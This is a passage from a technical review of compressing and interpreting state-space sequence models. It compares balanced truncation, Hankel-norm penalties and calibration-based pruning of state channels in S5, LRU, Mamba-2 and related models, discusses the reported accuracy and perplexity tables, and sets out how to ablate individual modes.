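Schwerdtner and colleagues applied the same Hankel penalty to harder benchmarks. They also let each layer keep a different number of dimensions, whereas Forgione and colleagues had cut every layer equally. Computing time was the main obstacle, because the penalty requires new Gramians at every training step.

The 2 × 2 rotation blocks in their state matrices make this cheaper. Each block has the form

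Aᵢ = ρᵢ × [cos αᵢ, sin αᵢ; −sin αᵢ, cos αᵢ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. At each step, a block rotates its two numbers by the angle αᵢ and multiplies them by ρᵢ, which stays below 1. Its eigenvalues are the conjugate pair ρᵢ(cos αᵢ ± j sin αᵢ), where j is the imaginary unit. One can cut the controllability Gramian P into 2 × 2 blocks as well, and each block Pᵢₖ then solves its own small equation:

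AᵢPᵢₖAₖᵀ − Pᵢₖ + BᵢBₖᵀ = 0

For 256 state dimensions, this gives 128 equations on the diagonal and 8,128 above it, and the rest follow by symmetry. Computing the Gramians this way takes time proportional to n², compared with n³ for the standard algorithm. With the penalty, training took 12% to 59% longer on the three tasks the researchers timed.

The same equation shows why separate blocks in the recurrence do not make the Gramian block-diagonal. The off-diagonal block Pᵢₖ is zero only if BᵢBₖᵀ is zero, which requires the two blocks to read from orthogonal mixtures of the input channels. In this design, the first input channel feeds every block with the same weight, so the blocks generally share some input. If the input is white noise, P is the covariance of the state, and Pᵢₖ measures how the states of the two blocks vary together. The output weights create the same kind of overlap in the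 observability Gramian Q. Giving each block its own input and output channels would remove the overlap, but Schwerdtner and colleagues note that this would limit what the layer can express.

The table gives the accuracy of their penalised networks after balanced truncation, without retraining. The last column repeats the result for ordinary training.

| Task | 60% removed | 70% | 80% | 90% | No penalty, 80% |
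|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 81.84 | 81.75 | 81.37 | 51.08 | 21.14 |
| Digits | 99.45 | 99.22 | 98.90 | 86.95 | 11.05 |
| Text | 87.26 | 87.16 | 86.97 | 86.40 | 51.32 |
| Pathfinder | 65.94 | 63.64 | 50.50 | 49.27 | 50.35 |
| Path-X | 87.74 | 82.82 | 54.02 | 51.97 | 50.16 |

At 80%, the penalty raised accuracy on Image, Digits and Text from near chance to good. These results are stable, with medians over three runs of 80.28%, 98.95% and 87.40% in a separate table. The results at 90% are less reliable, since the corresponding medians for Image and Digits are only 27.72% and 60.58%.

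The penalty barely changed the distribution of singular values on Pathfinder. The researchers chose the penalty's strength for each task by grid search, using 10⁻⁸ for Pathfinder, 10⁻⁵ for Digits and 10⁻³ for Text. It may have been too weak to change the Pathfinder network, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the singular values did change on Path-X with the same setting. Either way, the failure is poor evidence that Pathfinder needs many state dimensions.

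Schwerdtner and colleagues also tried an ℓ1 penalty on the entries of the rotation blocks, at six strengths. After 80% truncation, the best of these networks reached 69.90% on Image, 90.12% on Digits and 58.72% on Text, well below the networks trained with the Hankel penalty. The ℓ1 penalty beat the Hankel penalty only on Image at 90% truncation, with 55.54%. The reduction method may explain why these results differ from the tie on the aircraft data. The paper describes only balanced truncation, which also removed far fewer dimensions on the aircraft data after the modal penalty (56) than after the Hankel penalty (89). The modal penalty tied with the Hankel penalty only when singular perturbation preserved what the memoryless modes passed through.

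### Truncating a network while it learns

Chahine and colleagues applied balanced truncation to LRUs during training, in a method they call CompreSSM. On most tasks they attempted four truncations in the first 10% of training. Each attempt treats every layer as follows:

1. Compute the Gramians and Hankel singular values from the current weights.
2. Find the smallest r that keeps at least 1 − τ of the sum of these values, where τ is a chosen tolerance.
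3. If r is below 95% of the current state dimension, truncate the layer to r dimensions and convert it back to diagonal form. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
4. Continue training with the new weights.

Each truncation attempt applies the tolerance to the sum of the remaining singular values. Four truncations with τ = 0.15 could therefore discard up to 48% of the original sum, if the retained values did not change between attempts.

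Early truncation is safe only if directions that are weak early in training remain weak. Checking this requires matching each Hankel singular value at one training step with its successor at the next. These values are the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix H = (P^{1/2}QP^{1/2})^{1/2}. If a training step changes H by δH, then by Weyl's theorem no eigenvalue moves by more than the largest absolute eigenvalue of δH. For example, if the values are 5, 3 and 1 and none can move by more than 0.2, their possible ranges at the next step do not overlap, so the matching is certain. Where ranges did overlap, an assignment algorithm chose the most plausible matching.

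In a single layer with eight modes, the ranges rarely overlapped, and the order of the values settled early in training. For larger networks, the researchers recorded the values only every few thousand steps, which made the limits too loose to use, so they relied on the assignment algorithm alone. They acknowledge that theory does not guarantee a stable order. Weyl's theorem also applies only to the values, not to their associated directions. When two singular values are close, a small change in the weights can rotate their directions by a large angle, so a smooth curve on such a plot need not follow the same memory throughout.

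For each task, the next table compares CompreSSM at its strongest setting with reported results to networks that had the smaller state from the start. Each accuracy is the mean of the best three of five runs. The Image task comes from CIFAR10, a collection of pictures.

| Task | Full modes per layer | Full accuracy | Reduced modes per layer | CompreSSM | Trained small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 384 | 86.5 | 57 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
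| Digits | 256 | 97.3 | 13 | 95.9 | 92.6 |
| ListOps | 256 | 49.7 | 82 | 51.8 | 46.3 |
| Retrieval | 256 | 87.3 | 84 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Text | 192 | 84.7 | 95 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| Pathfinder | 256 | 98.3 | 35 | 96.6 | 97.3 |

On CIFAR10, 57 modes per layer were enough for 84.4% accuracy, but a network that started with 57 did not reach that accuracy. Extra modes can therefore help during training even if they can be removed afterwards. Starting with extra modes gave no gain on Retrieval, Text or Pathfinder, where small networks did about as well. The gain on ListOps is less certain, because with about 110 modes CompreSSM scored 48.2% and the network trained at that size from the start scored 49.4%.

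A control experiment on Digits tested whether it matters which directions are removed. Chahine and colleagues reduced a single-layer network from 256 to 32 dimensions in four steps during the first 10% of training, with ten seeds for each version:

- When they removed the directions with the smallest singular values, accuracy stayed close to that of the full network.
- When they removed random directions, accuracy dropped but recovered to slightly above that of a network trained with 32 modes from the start.
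- When they removed the directions with the largest singular values, accuracy collapsed, and the remaining 90% of training did not repair the damage.

All three versions ended with 32 dimensions, so the number of dimensions alone did not determine the outcome. This is good evidence that strong directions matter as a group, but it does not show that each has a separate function. The result also did not hold for every architecture. In a Mamba model trained on Text, removing random directions was competitive with removing the weakest ones, although its results varied more.

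The researchers also tried a version guided by validation accuracy (accuracy on examples kept out of training). It removes 10% of the state at a time and trains briefly after each cut. If accuracy has dropped by more than 1%, it restores the previous network and stops reducing the state. On Digits, the final size ranged from 15 to 230 modes across seeds, and the 15-mode network scored 96.8%. Chahine and colleagues suggest that this version adapts to the "intrinsic compressibility" of each training run.

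The stopping rule could explain much of that range more simply. Removing 10% of 256 modes leaves 230, so the largest network must have passed one check and failed the next. Reaching 15 modes takes about 27 successful reductions. A single unlucky measurement could have stopped the reduction of a network that was just as compressible as the others. In the control experiment, the networks for the same task shrank to 32 dimensions with little loss on average over ten seeds. The range is therefore stronger evidence that such a count can be unreliable than that the networks needed different numbers of dimensions.

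### Whether ordinary training leaves surplus directions

The teams disagree about what happens without any intervention. Schwerdtner and colleagues write that ordinary training typically produces Hankel singular values that decay slowly, so the layers compress poorly. Chahine and colleagues report that a few values soon dominate and the small ones approach zero on Digits, Text, CIFAR10 and ListOps.

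The sizes of their own compressed networks are more mixed. With a tolerance of 2%, CompreSSM kept 11% of the state on Digits, 51% on Pathfinder, 79% on Retrieval, 84% on ListOps and 85% on CIFAR10. It removed nothing on Text, so more than about 95% of the directions were needed to make up 98% of the sum. Most of these figures fit Schwerdtner and colleagues' description better. Digits is also unusual because its network had a single layer with 256 modes for only eight channels, and the researchers attempted truncation throughout training.

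Initialisation can change how compressible a trained model is, even on a single task. Yu, Mahoney and Erichson (2024), in *HOPE for a Robust Parameterization of Long-memory State Space Models*, trained S4D networks on CIFAR10 with different initialisations. After ten passes through the data, the share of singular values above 1% of the largest one in the same single-channel system was 27.87% with one initialisation and over 87.82% with a standard one. They also proved that when the eigenvalues of a diagonal system are drawn uniformly from the unit disk and its weight products from a normal distribution, the number of non-negligible singular values grows only roughly as the square root of the number of modes. Diagonal layers therefore don't have slowly decaying singular values by default, and much depends on the initialisation.

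Part of the disagreement comes from different measures of decay. A layer with one singular value of 1 and 255 values of 0.009 has one important direction by the 1% criterion. But the 255 small values make up 70% of the sum, so a method that preserves 98% of the sum would keep nearly all of them.

### Whether the penalty costs accuracy

Yu and colleagues regard fast decay of the singular values as harmful. With the initialisation that ended at 27.87%, training the state-space layers gave lower accuracy than freezing them at their starting values. A third initialisation, whose singular values decayed fast from the start, did poorly whether the layers were trained or frozen. Schwerdtner and colleagues, in contrast, forced fast decay and report that accuracy remained high.

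These findings are compatible if the harm comes from how the directions disappear. Yu and colleagues showed that the first of these networks had large weights and eigenvalues close to the stability limit, which made its layers very sensitive to small parameter changes. Its loss of directions may have been a side effect of unstable training. A penalty instead reduces the singular values while the network is still being trained to give correct answers. "Fast decay" is also relative, since 27.87% of 64 modes is about 18 directions per channel, or about 2,300 in a layer with 128 channels. The penalised Image networks of Schwerdtner and colleagues kept an average of 77 per layer after 80% truncation.

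It is less clear how much a penalty lowers performance at full size. On the aircraft data, the Hankel penalty lowered the average fit from 84.2% to 83.4% before any reduction. Chahine and colleagues found a larger drop on Digits, from 97.3% for the full-size LRU without their penalty to 95.9% with it. The penalised LRU still scored 95.8% after truncation to 28 dimensions, but a network trained with 28 modes from the start scored 96.0%.

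Their penalty may have been too strong. They used a weight of 0.1 and credited it to Forgione and colleagues, whose paper gives 0.01. Schwerdtner and colleagues used 0.00001 on Digits. The weights are not directly comparable, because the networks differ and the penalty sums singular values over all layers. However, the penalised Digits network of Schwerdtner and colleagues reached 99.45% with 60% of its state removed, close to the 99.55% that Gwak and colleagues reported for a full S5 network without a penalty. A Hankel penalty therefore need not reduce accuracy much on this task. On Image and Text, the penalised networks scored below the full S5 networks, but they also read each sequence in only one direction, so the penalty may not explain the lower scores. Forgione and colleagues left a fuller study of the penalty's strength to future work.

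### How many modes a task needs

The aircraft experiment shows most clearly that the number of modes a network needs depends on its training as well as its task. The three networks had the same design, and their average fits differed by only one percentage point. But the best reduction method left 57 dimensions per layer after ordinary training and nine after training with either penalty.

Results on Pathfinder show a similar pattern across different designs. Chahine and colleagues trained LRUs with 35 modes per layer that reached 97.3%. Since each LRU mode can stand for a conjugate pair, this is equivalent to at most 70 state dimensions in an S5 layer. The penalised networks of Schwerdtner and colleagues scored only 63.64% when truncated to an average of 77 dimensions. The task can therefore be solved with a small state, but the penalised networks had not learned a solution that survived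 the truncation.

*Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (2025) proposes a measure of how much of its state a model uses. The paper reports that initialisation methods and penalties based on this measure improved the balance between performance and efficiency in recurrent models.

If a small network solves a task, the task requires no more modes than that network has. But if a large network fails after truncation, the task may still not require more modes than remained, because a network trained differently might have survived the same truncation. The pruning ratios for LAST and AIRE-Prune therefore apply to S5 networks trained in a particular way. Similarly, even if deleting one mode ruins a network, another network with the same accuracy may have no corresponding mode.

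## Pruning state channels in Mamba-type models

The norms behind LAST and AIRE-Prune do not apply to selective layers because the recurrence in these layers changes with each token. Chahine and colleagues proposed averaging the changing dynamics over inputs. Most pruning methods for Mamba-type language models instead run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and score each state channel by how active it is, so the scores depend on the text. In Mamba-2, a state channel is not a memory with its own timescale.

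### From timescales to addresses

The original Mamba multiplies the content of each memory by exp(δA) at each step. The step size δ depends on the input, while A is a learned negative constant with a separate value for each pair of network channel and state channel. If two memories in the same network channel have A = −1 and A = −8, the second fades eight times as fast, whatever the value of δ. A memory's half-life therefore changes from token to token, but its timescale relative to other memories in the same network channel stays fixed. Each state channel contains one memory for every network channel, so deleting a state channel deletes all of those memories.

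Mamba-2 gives all the state channels of a head the same decay factor aₜ. With the direct term left out, the head computes

Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + ΔₜxₜBₜᵀ

yₜ = HₜCₜ

Here xₜ is the head's input, and Hₜ is a table with one column per state channel. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, each head has 64 rows and 128 columns. Unrolling the recurrence shows that an earlier input xₛ enters the output with the weight

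(aₛ₊₁ × … × aₜ) Δₛ (Bₛ · Cₜ)

The vector Bₛ determines where in the state the head writes xₛ, and Cₜ determines where it reads. Deleting a state channel removes one term from the dot product Bₛ · Cₜ and leaves the decay unchanged.

Suppose a head with two state channels stores one word at the address (1, 1) and another at (1, −1). Reading at (1, 1) returns the first word with weight 2 and the second with weight 0. Pruning the second channel reduces both addresses to 1, so every reading returns an equal mixture of the two words. Because each word was stored across both channels, removing one channel mixes the words together rather than erasing a particular stretch of the past.

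The recurrence in a Mamba-2 head has no preferred set of state channels. Rotating every B and C by the same matrix leaves all their products unchanged, so the head has infinitely many equivalent sets of coordinates, unlike a layer with distinct eigenvalues. In *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, Nazari and Rusch (2026) prove this invariance for DeltaNet, a related design whose keys and queries correspond to B and C. They also explain that a short convolution before the recurrence fixes the coordinates in practice, because it filters each key and query channel separately and a rotation would mix channels that have different filters. State channels are therefore real units of the computation that produces these vectors, but not of the memory itself.

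### Scoring channels on sample text

Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, score a Mamba-2 state channel by the squares of its content and of its read weight:

Sᵢ² = average over texts, heads and rows of the sum over t of (Hₜ,ᵢ)²(Cₜ,ᵢ)²

They present this as an approximation to balanced truncation, with the first factor standing in for the controllability Gramian and the second for the observability Gramian, but the method never changes coordinates. Channel i adds Hₜ,ᵢCₜ,ᵢ to the output, so the score is the energy of that contribution, measured on text. It correctly gives the local error from deleting one channel, but it ignores the cross terms when several are deleted at once.

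Both factors in the score help. With half the channels removed from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 14.23 when channels were chosen by the full score, 14.56 by content alone and 16.16 by read weight alone. The size of a channel's weights is a poor substitute for its measured energy, as a plot of all 6,144 state channels in that model showed no positive correlation between the two.

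Nvidia's engineers used a similar score to compress Nemotron-3-Super, a hybrid language model with 120.7 billion parameters. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, describe the score as

score = average over tokens and heads of |gₜ ⊙ yₜ,ᵢ|

where yₜ,ᵢ is the contribution of channel i, and gₜ is the gate that multiplies the layer's output, entry by entry, before normalisation. A channel with a large contribution can therefore score low if the gate usually blocks it. The engineers averaged over 67 million tokens and ranked the channels within each of a layer's eight groups of heads.

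Averaging squares gives more weight to rare, large contributions than averaging absolute values does. Suppose one channel contributes 10 on one token in a thousand and nothing otherwise, while another always contributes 0.2. Their root mean squares are 0.32 and 0.2, so pruning by a score like GHOST's keeps the rare channel. Their mean absolute values are 0.01 and 0.2, so pruning by a score like Nvidia's removes the rare channel, even though it may matter a great deal on a few tokens.

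*PerfMamba* (Asif, Kashaniyan and colleagues, 2025) uses the average step size Δ to measure a channel's activity, which is hard to justify. Mamba-2 computes one Δ per head, so this score cannot distinguish the state channels within a head, as Menezes and Kyrillidis point out. Asif and colleagues themselves say that a small Δ preserves the existing state, so a low score may identify the channels with the longest memory instead of idle channels.

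For the original Mamba, Tuo and Wang (2025), in *SparseSSM*, score each memory's decay parameter as

score = A_log² × (sum of the memory's squared content over all texts and steps)

where A = −exp(A_log). The score approximates the increase in error from setting A_log to zero. The algorithm applies it at every time step and prunes the parameters that most often rank among the lowest.

Setting A_log to zero resets A to −1 rather than deleting the memory. At a step size of 0.01, this lengthens the half-life of a memory with A = −16 from about 4 steps to about 69. The score includes the factor A_log², which is small when A is already close to −1, so a heavily used memory can score low because the reset would hardly change it.

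All these rules score channels one at a time. Nazari and Rusch also tested a rule that chooses a set of channels together, favouring those whose key and query activations are least redundant with one another. It performed about as well as a rule that uses gradients to estimate how much removing a channel would change the model's error.

### Deletion without retraining

Menezes and Kyrillidis pruned Mamba-2 models without retraining, using 128 samples of Wikipedia text. They worked through the layers in order, rescoring each one after pruning those before it. The table shows the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was 13.17 before pruning.

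| Channels removed | GHOST | Gradient score | Random | Weight magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.24 | 13.18 | 13.52 | 427.7 |
| 30% | 13.51 | 13.26 | 15.04 | 22.39 |
| 50% | 14.23 | 13.94 | 17.77 | 29.34 |
| 70% | 16.16 | 4,255 | 30.14 | 39.96 |
| 90% | 25.07 | 4,690 | 64.21 | 69.49 |

Removing half the channels raised perplexity by 8% with GHOST and by 35% with random selection. The choice of channels clearly matters, but even random deletion left a working language model. The same cut with GHOST harmed smaller models more, raising perplexity by 12% at 130 million parameters and by 6% at 2.7 billion.

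The perplexity of 427.7 at 10% pruning is odd because perplexity at 30% was only 22.39. Weight magnitudes do not depend on the pruning ratio, so the channels removed at 10% should also be among those removed at 30%. If the 427.7 figure is right, removing more channels reversed most of the damage. This could happen if the channels' contributions had been cancelling each other out, or the figure could result from a numerical fault.

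Random deletion could also do severe damage. Removing a random half of the channels raised perplexity from 14.97 to 5,197 in the 780-million-parameter model, and from 11.15 to 451.7 in Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 layers and attention. Pruning with GHOST instead gave perplexities of 16.13 and 11.80. As in the S5 models, the remaining channels evidently cannot make up for the loss of some channels or combinations of channels.

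Tuo and Wang separately tested resetting scattered decay parameters and deleting whole state channels in the original Mamba. Resetting half the decay parameters in the 370-million-parameter model left average accuracy on five tasks almost unchanged (47.49% before and 47.47% after), but raised perplexity from 14.32 to 19.27. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 53.98% to 51.54%. Their claim of no accuracy loss therefore fits the 370-million-parameter model better than the whole range of sizes.

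Tuo and Wang deleted whole channels only from the 370-million-parameter model. Deleting half the channels according to their score gave a perplexity of 18.13 and an accuracy of 46.31%, compared with 117.0 and 37.98% when the channels were chosen by parameter size. Without a random baseline, it is unclear how much of this gap is due to a good score and how much to a bad comparison rule. Deleting whole channels raised perplexity slightly less than resetting the same share of scattered parameters, which fits their observation that the lowest-scoring parameters cluster in particular state channels.

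Other studies of pruning scattered weights provide even less evidence about memory. In *Efficient Unstructured Pruning of Mamba State-Space Models for Resource-Constrained Environments*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) zeroed half of the individual state-space parameters in a Mamba model and fine-tuned it, and perplexity rose only from 19.8 to 20.2. Zeroing individual weights can leave every state channel in use, so such results do not show how many channels a model needs.

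Asif and colleagues tested their score on a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters. Removing up to 30% of the state channels lowered average accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks by 0.7%. With 90% removed, accuracy fell from 65% to 60% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and from 57% to 25% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy on OpenBookQA stayed at 20–22% throughout, but guessing on its four-option questions would give 25%. The model therefore showed no measurable ability on this task even before pruning, so the result, which Asif and colleagues call remarkably stable, doesn't show that pruning preserved any. The study doesn't compare the score with random or magnitude pruning and reports no perplexity figures, so it offers little evidence that the score finds dispensable channels.

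### Models that resist pruning

Ghattas, Hassid and Schwartz (2025), in *On Pruning State-Space LLMs*, removed state channels from four models using a gradient score computed on 20 Wikipedia samples. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, where guessing would give about 29%.

| Model | Unpruned | 25% removed | 50% removed | 50% removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Mamba-1.5B | 59% | 58% | 54% | 58% |
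| Smol-Mamba-1.9B | 61% | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| Mamba-2-2.7B | 60% | 53% | 47% | 48% |
| HLM-3B (hybrid) | 64% | 30% | 29% | 30% |

Ghattas and colleagues conclude that removing state channels reduces performance only slightly in three of the four models, but their figures support this for only two. Mamba-2-2.7B lost 13 points, and fine-tuning recovered only one. Menezes and Kyrillidis also removed half the channels from a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, using a gradient score, but perplexity rose only from 11.46 to 11.50. The two studies differ in the amount of calibration text, the details of the score and the test. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, the same kind of text used to choose the channels, is the easier test.

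The hybrid probably fell to guessing because the wrong channels were removed, not because it needs nearly all of them. In Zamba2-1.2B, the gradient score of Menezes and Kyrillidis also failed, with a perplexity of 300 million, although GHOST removed as many channels with little loss. Menezes and Kyrillidis suspect that the attention layers distort the gradients.

Ghattas and colleagues also cut rows of the state table. Removing a quarter of them lowered Phi-Mamba to 40% and the other three models to about chance. This suggests that making a head's addresses coarser does less damage than storing fewer values at each address. However, the comparison is confounded because cutting rows also removes part of the layer's output projection, which was especially sensitive to pruning in separate tests on Mamba-2-2.7B.

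### What retraining hides

In Nemotron-3-Super, the engineers reduced the state of each Mamba-2 layer from 8 × 128 to 8 × 96 channels. Immediately after the cut, the model averaged 68.8 on seven benchmarks when they removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the channels, but 7.4 when they removed a random quarter. The unpruned model's published results on the same benchmarks average about 70, so the low-scoring channels were nearly dispensable as a group.

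The engineers then trained both versions to imitate the original model (knowledge distillation), and the difference between them disappeared. Careful selection still did better only when they removed most of the channels. Nazari and Rusch found something similar in a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters. After they removed half the channels and fine-tuned the model, average accuracy on general tasks was 58.0% with their joint selection rule and 57.8% with random selection.

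As with the S4D channels that Deano and colleagues removed, recovery after retraining does not show that the deleted channels were unused, because the network can reorganise around those that remain. The same problem affects *Minitron-SSM* (2025), which describes reducing a hybrid model from 8 to 4 billion parameters. The method combines Mamba pruning with cuts to other parts of the network, followed by distillation, so the final accuracy does not show how much the Mamba channels contributed.

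### Recall suffers more than general language modelling

If state channels form addresses, losing them should matter most when a model has to find one item among many. The results broadly fit this prediction. When Menezes and Kyrillidis removed half the state channels from the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, accuracy fell only from 73.34% to 73.12% on PIQA and from 64.23% to 63.72% on ARC-Easy. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, accuracy fell from 65.55% to 51.76%. They calibrated the method separately on each task, so a mismatch between Wikipedia calibration text and LAMBADA does not explain the drop.

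The task format explains some of the contrast. On a multiple-choice task, the model only has to score the right option above the others, whereas on LAMBADA it has to produce the exact word. Pruning by the gradient score did better than GHOST on LAMBADA, at 59.23%, so part of the loss came from GHOST's choice of channels.

Nazari and Rusch tested retrieval more directly. The table compares models before pruning with models that were fine-tuned after losing half the key and query channels in their recurrent layers, which were selected with the joint rule. In the needle test, a model must find a fact planted in a text of about 4,000 tokens. RULER is a broader set of long-context tasks at the same length.

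| Model | Measure | Unpruned | Half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet 1.3B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet 1.3B | General tasks | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet 1.3B | Needle test | 81.3% | 61.9% |
| Gated DeltaNet 1.3B | RULER | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (hybrid) | Needle test | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (hybrid) | RULER | 93.9% | 93.6% |

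The pruned model became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text but much worse at finding facts. Judged by perplexity alone, the deleted channels would have seemed redundant. The improvement in perplexity probably came from the fine-tuning, which could also have affected retrieval. Fine-tuning an unpruned model in the same way would separate the effects of pruning from those of fine-tuning.

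The hybrid, Qwen3.5, lost almost nothing. Nazari and Rusch suggest that its attention layers give it a separate way to retrieve distant information, since they can look back at individual tokens. This is plausible because Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 struggled to extract facts from loosely structured documents, and they expect designers to compensate by adding attention. But Qwen3.5 is also about seven times larger and was far better at retrieval before pruning, so the comparison does not show that attention was the cause.

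Nemotron's results are consistent with this. On RULER with million-token texts, the final compressed model scored 92.2 and the original scored 93.9. The compressed model had also lost much of its feed-forward capacity and been retrained extensively, so the scores show only that a hybrid with a smaller state can still retrieve well.

### Whether the needed channels depend on the text

Pruning studies test this less directly than Bhattacharya's measurements do. They choose which channels to prune using one kind of text, then evaluate the pruned model on another.

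Nazari and Rusch removed 75% of the channels from a 370-million-parameter DeltaNet and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text before any fine-tuning. With the gradient score, perplexity was 44.9 after calibration on web pages, 53.8 after calibration on books and 51.0 after calibration on a mixed collection. With the joint rule, it stayed between 41.5 and 41.7 for all three. The gradient score must therefore have picked different channels for different texts. The joint rule's results show that any of the three sources can yield a set of channels that works about equally well on Wikipedia text, perhaps because the rule favors varied addresses over the ones a particular text uses most.

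Within a single kind of text, the amount of calibration data also had little effect on GHOST. Calibrating on 8 Wikipedia samples instead of 128 raised perplexity only from 14.23 to 14.28, and calibrating on passages of 128 tokens instead of 2,048 gave 14.27. Menezes and Kyrillidis argue that their method finds channels that are fundamentally important, because models pruned on Wikipedia text also did well on code and mathematics. The evidence is thin. On code, the unpruned model solved 11 of 164 problems (6.71%), while GHOST's version solved 9 and the version pruned by gradients solved 8. On mathematics, GHOST's version scored 25.66%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and so did the version pruned by weight magnitude, which had nearly lost the ability to write code.

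The experiments suggest that in many Mamba-type models, a large share of state channels contributes little on average to the output on the calibration text. None of these studies identifies what a particular deleted or surviving channel does. Removing half the state channels from the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 deletes 3,072 at once, and the cut to Nemotron deletes 10,240. The drop in needle-test accuracy was also measured for the whole set of deleted channels, so it could just as easily come from slightly less precise addresses throughout the network as from the loss of a few channels devoted to retrieval.

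## Ablating chosen modes to learn what they do

To prune a network, researchers look for modes whose loss will not matter, but to interpret one, they ablate a mode they expect to matter. They predict which behaviour will fail without it, then measure that behaviour along with others that should survive. For example, if a slow mode carries a cue across a gap of 700 steps, deleting it should damage recall after 700 steps but not after 10.

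No one appears to have published such a test on single modes in a trained S4D, S5 or LRU network. The closest studies remove groups of channels or units from Mamba models and older recurrent networks. The gap is surprising because modes in a time-invariant diagonal layer are unusually easy to remove cleanly.

### Exact removal within one layer

One can remove mode i either at the readout, by setting its output weights Cᵢ to zero, or from the recurrence, by holding its content xᵢ at zero at every step. In the first case, the mode keeps running but no longer contributes to the output. Both methods change the layer's output from Cx(k) to Cx(k) − Cᵢxᵢ(k), because no other mode uses xᵢ in its update. The same holds for a real oscillation if one removes both members of the conjugate pair.

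The equivalence fails for a direction that mixes modes with different eigenvalues. Suppose two modes have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, each with a state of 1 and an output weight of 1. Their difference, x₁ − x₂, is zero. After one step with no new input, the recurrence changes the states to 0.9 and 0.5, so the difference becomes 0.4.

The effect of removing this direction depends on where it is removed. The output is the sum of the two modes, so removing their difference at the readout leaves the output unchanged, at 0.35 after ten steps. Removing the difference from the recurrence means replacing both modes' contents with their average at every step. The average then shrinks by a factor of 0.7 each time, and the output after ten steps is only 0.06. Balanced directions generally have the same problem, so anyone who ablates one has to specify where.

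Researchers can also time the ablation of a mode precisely. If they erase mode i once, at step s, the output j steps later changes by exactly −Cᵢλᵢʲxᵢ(s). With |λ| = 0.99, the size of this change halves every 69 steps. Researchers can therefore erase a memory between the cue and the question, and know in advance how long the erasure will affect the layer's output.

In a Mamba-2 head, every fixed direction across the state channels has this property, because all the channels share one decay factor. Menezes and Kyrillidis delete a state channel by zeroing the weights and filters that produce its entries in both B and C, although removing its entry in C alone would give the same head output. But the channels don't have separate timescales, so timescales can't be used to predict what each channel does.

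In conventional recurrent networks, units feed one another through a nonlinear function, so modes and their timescales are only approximations that hold near particular states. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) made such approximations for networks that classify the sentiment of reviews. In its example, the slowest mode took about 1,000 steps to decay to 37% of its starting value, and the next two took about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few modes could carry information from beginning to end. In an S5 layer, the eigenvalues give these decay times directly, and the times hold for every state.

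### What happens after the layer

After the next nonlinearity, the effects of removing modes separately need not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose two modes contribute 3 and −2 to a number, which then passes through an activation function that turns negative values into zero. The result is 1. Removing the first mode makes it 0, a change of −1, and removing the second makes it 3, a change of +2. These changes add up to +1, but removing both modes makes the result 0, a change of −1.

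Gates and normalisation mix the contributions further, and later layers receive a different input. Those layers keep the same eigenvalues and weights in S5, but in Mamba they compute new step sizes, input weights and output weights from the altered input, so ablating one memory can change how quickly memories in later layers fade.

Later layers may also compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer partly made up for the loss without retraining. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports similar self-repair after single attention heads were removed. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and part of it came from the final normalisation, which rescaled what remained. Both papers studied Transformers, but many state-space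 models also contain normalisation layers.

The other modes in a time-invariant layer can't compensate for an ablated mode, because their updates don't depend on it, so any self-repair must happen after that layer. A researcher can compare exactly what the layer's output lost with the change in the final answer. Rerunning the ablation with the normalisation scale held at its original value then shows how much of the repair disappears.

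### What to put in a mode's place

Setting a mode to zero is only one way to ablate it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that results depend on whether researchers replace an activation with zero, its mean, a value from another input or an optimised value, and that many studies don't explicitly state this choice.

The choice between zeroing a mode and replacing its content with the mean matters most for slow modes that do not oscillate. Suppose a mode has eigenvalue 0.999 and input weight 1, and its inputs are independent with mean 0.1 and variance 1. Its content settles around 100 and typically fluctuates by about 22. Zeroing the mode removes a large constant as well as the memory, and the network may fail just because the next nonlinearity receives values far outside its usual range. Replacing the content with its mean removes only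 the fluctuations, which carry the information about a particular sequence. For a mode with the same decay that rotates by 0.1 radians per step, the mean content has a magnitude of only about 1, so the two replacements are nearly the same.

Resampling replaces the mode's content with its content from a different sequence, so the values stay realistic but carry the wrong information. In a diagonal layer, one can run the mode on the other sequence and insert its entire history without disturbing the rest of the layer. When resampling two modes together, both histories should come from the same sequence. Otherwise, two modes that normally cancel would stop cancelling, and the mismatch would cause the damage.

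Existing work on Mamba applies these replacements to whole layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) replaces the combined output of a layer's convolution and state-space recurrence with its mean at chosen words. The results suggest that layers 43 to 48 pass important information about a sentence's subject to later words. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses zero and resample ablation on a 370-million-parameter model, and its experiments suggest that layers 0 and 39 are important for that task. A layer contains thousands of memories, so we can learn little about any one of them from these results.

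### Removing memories by timescale

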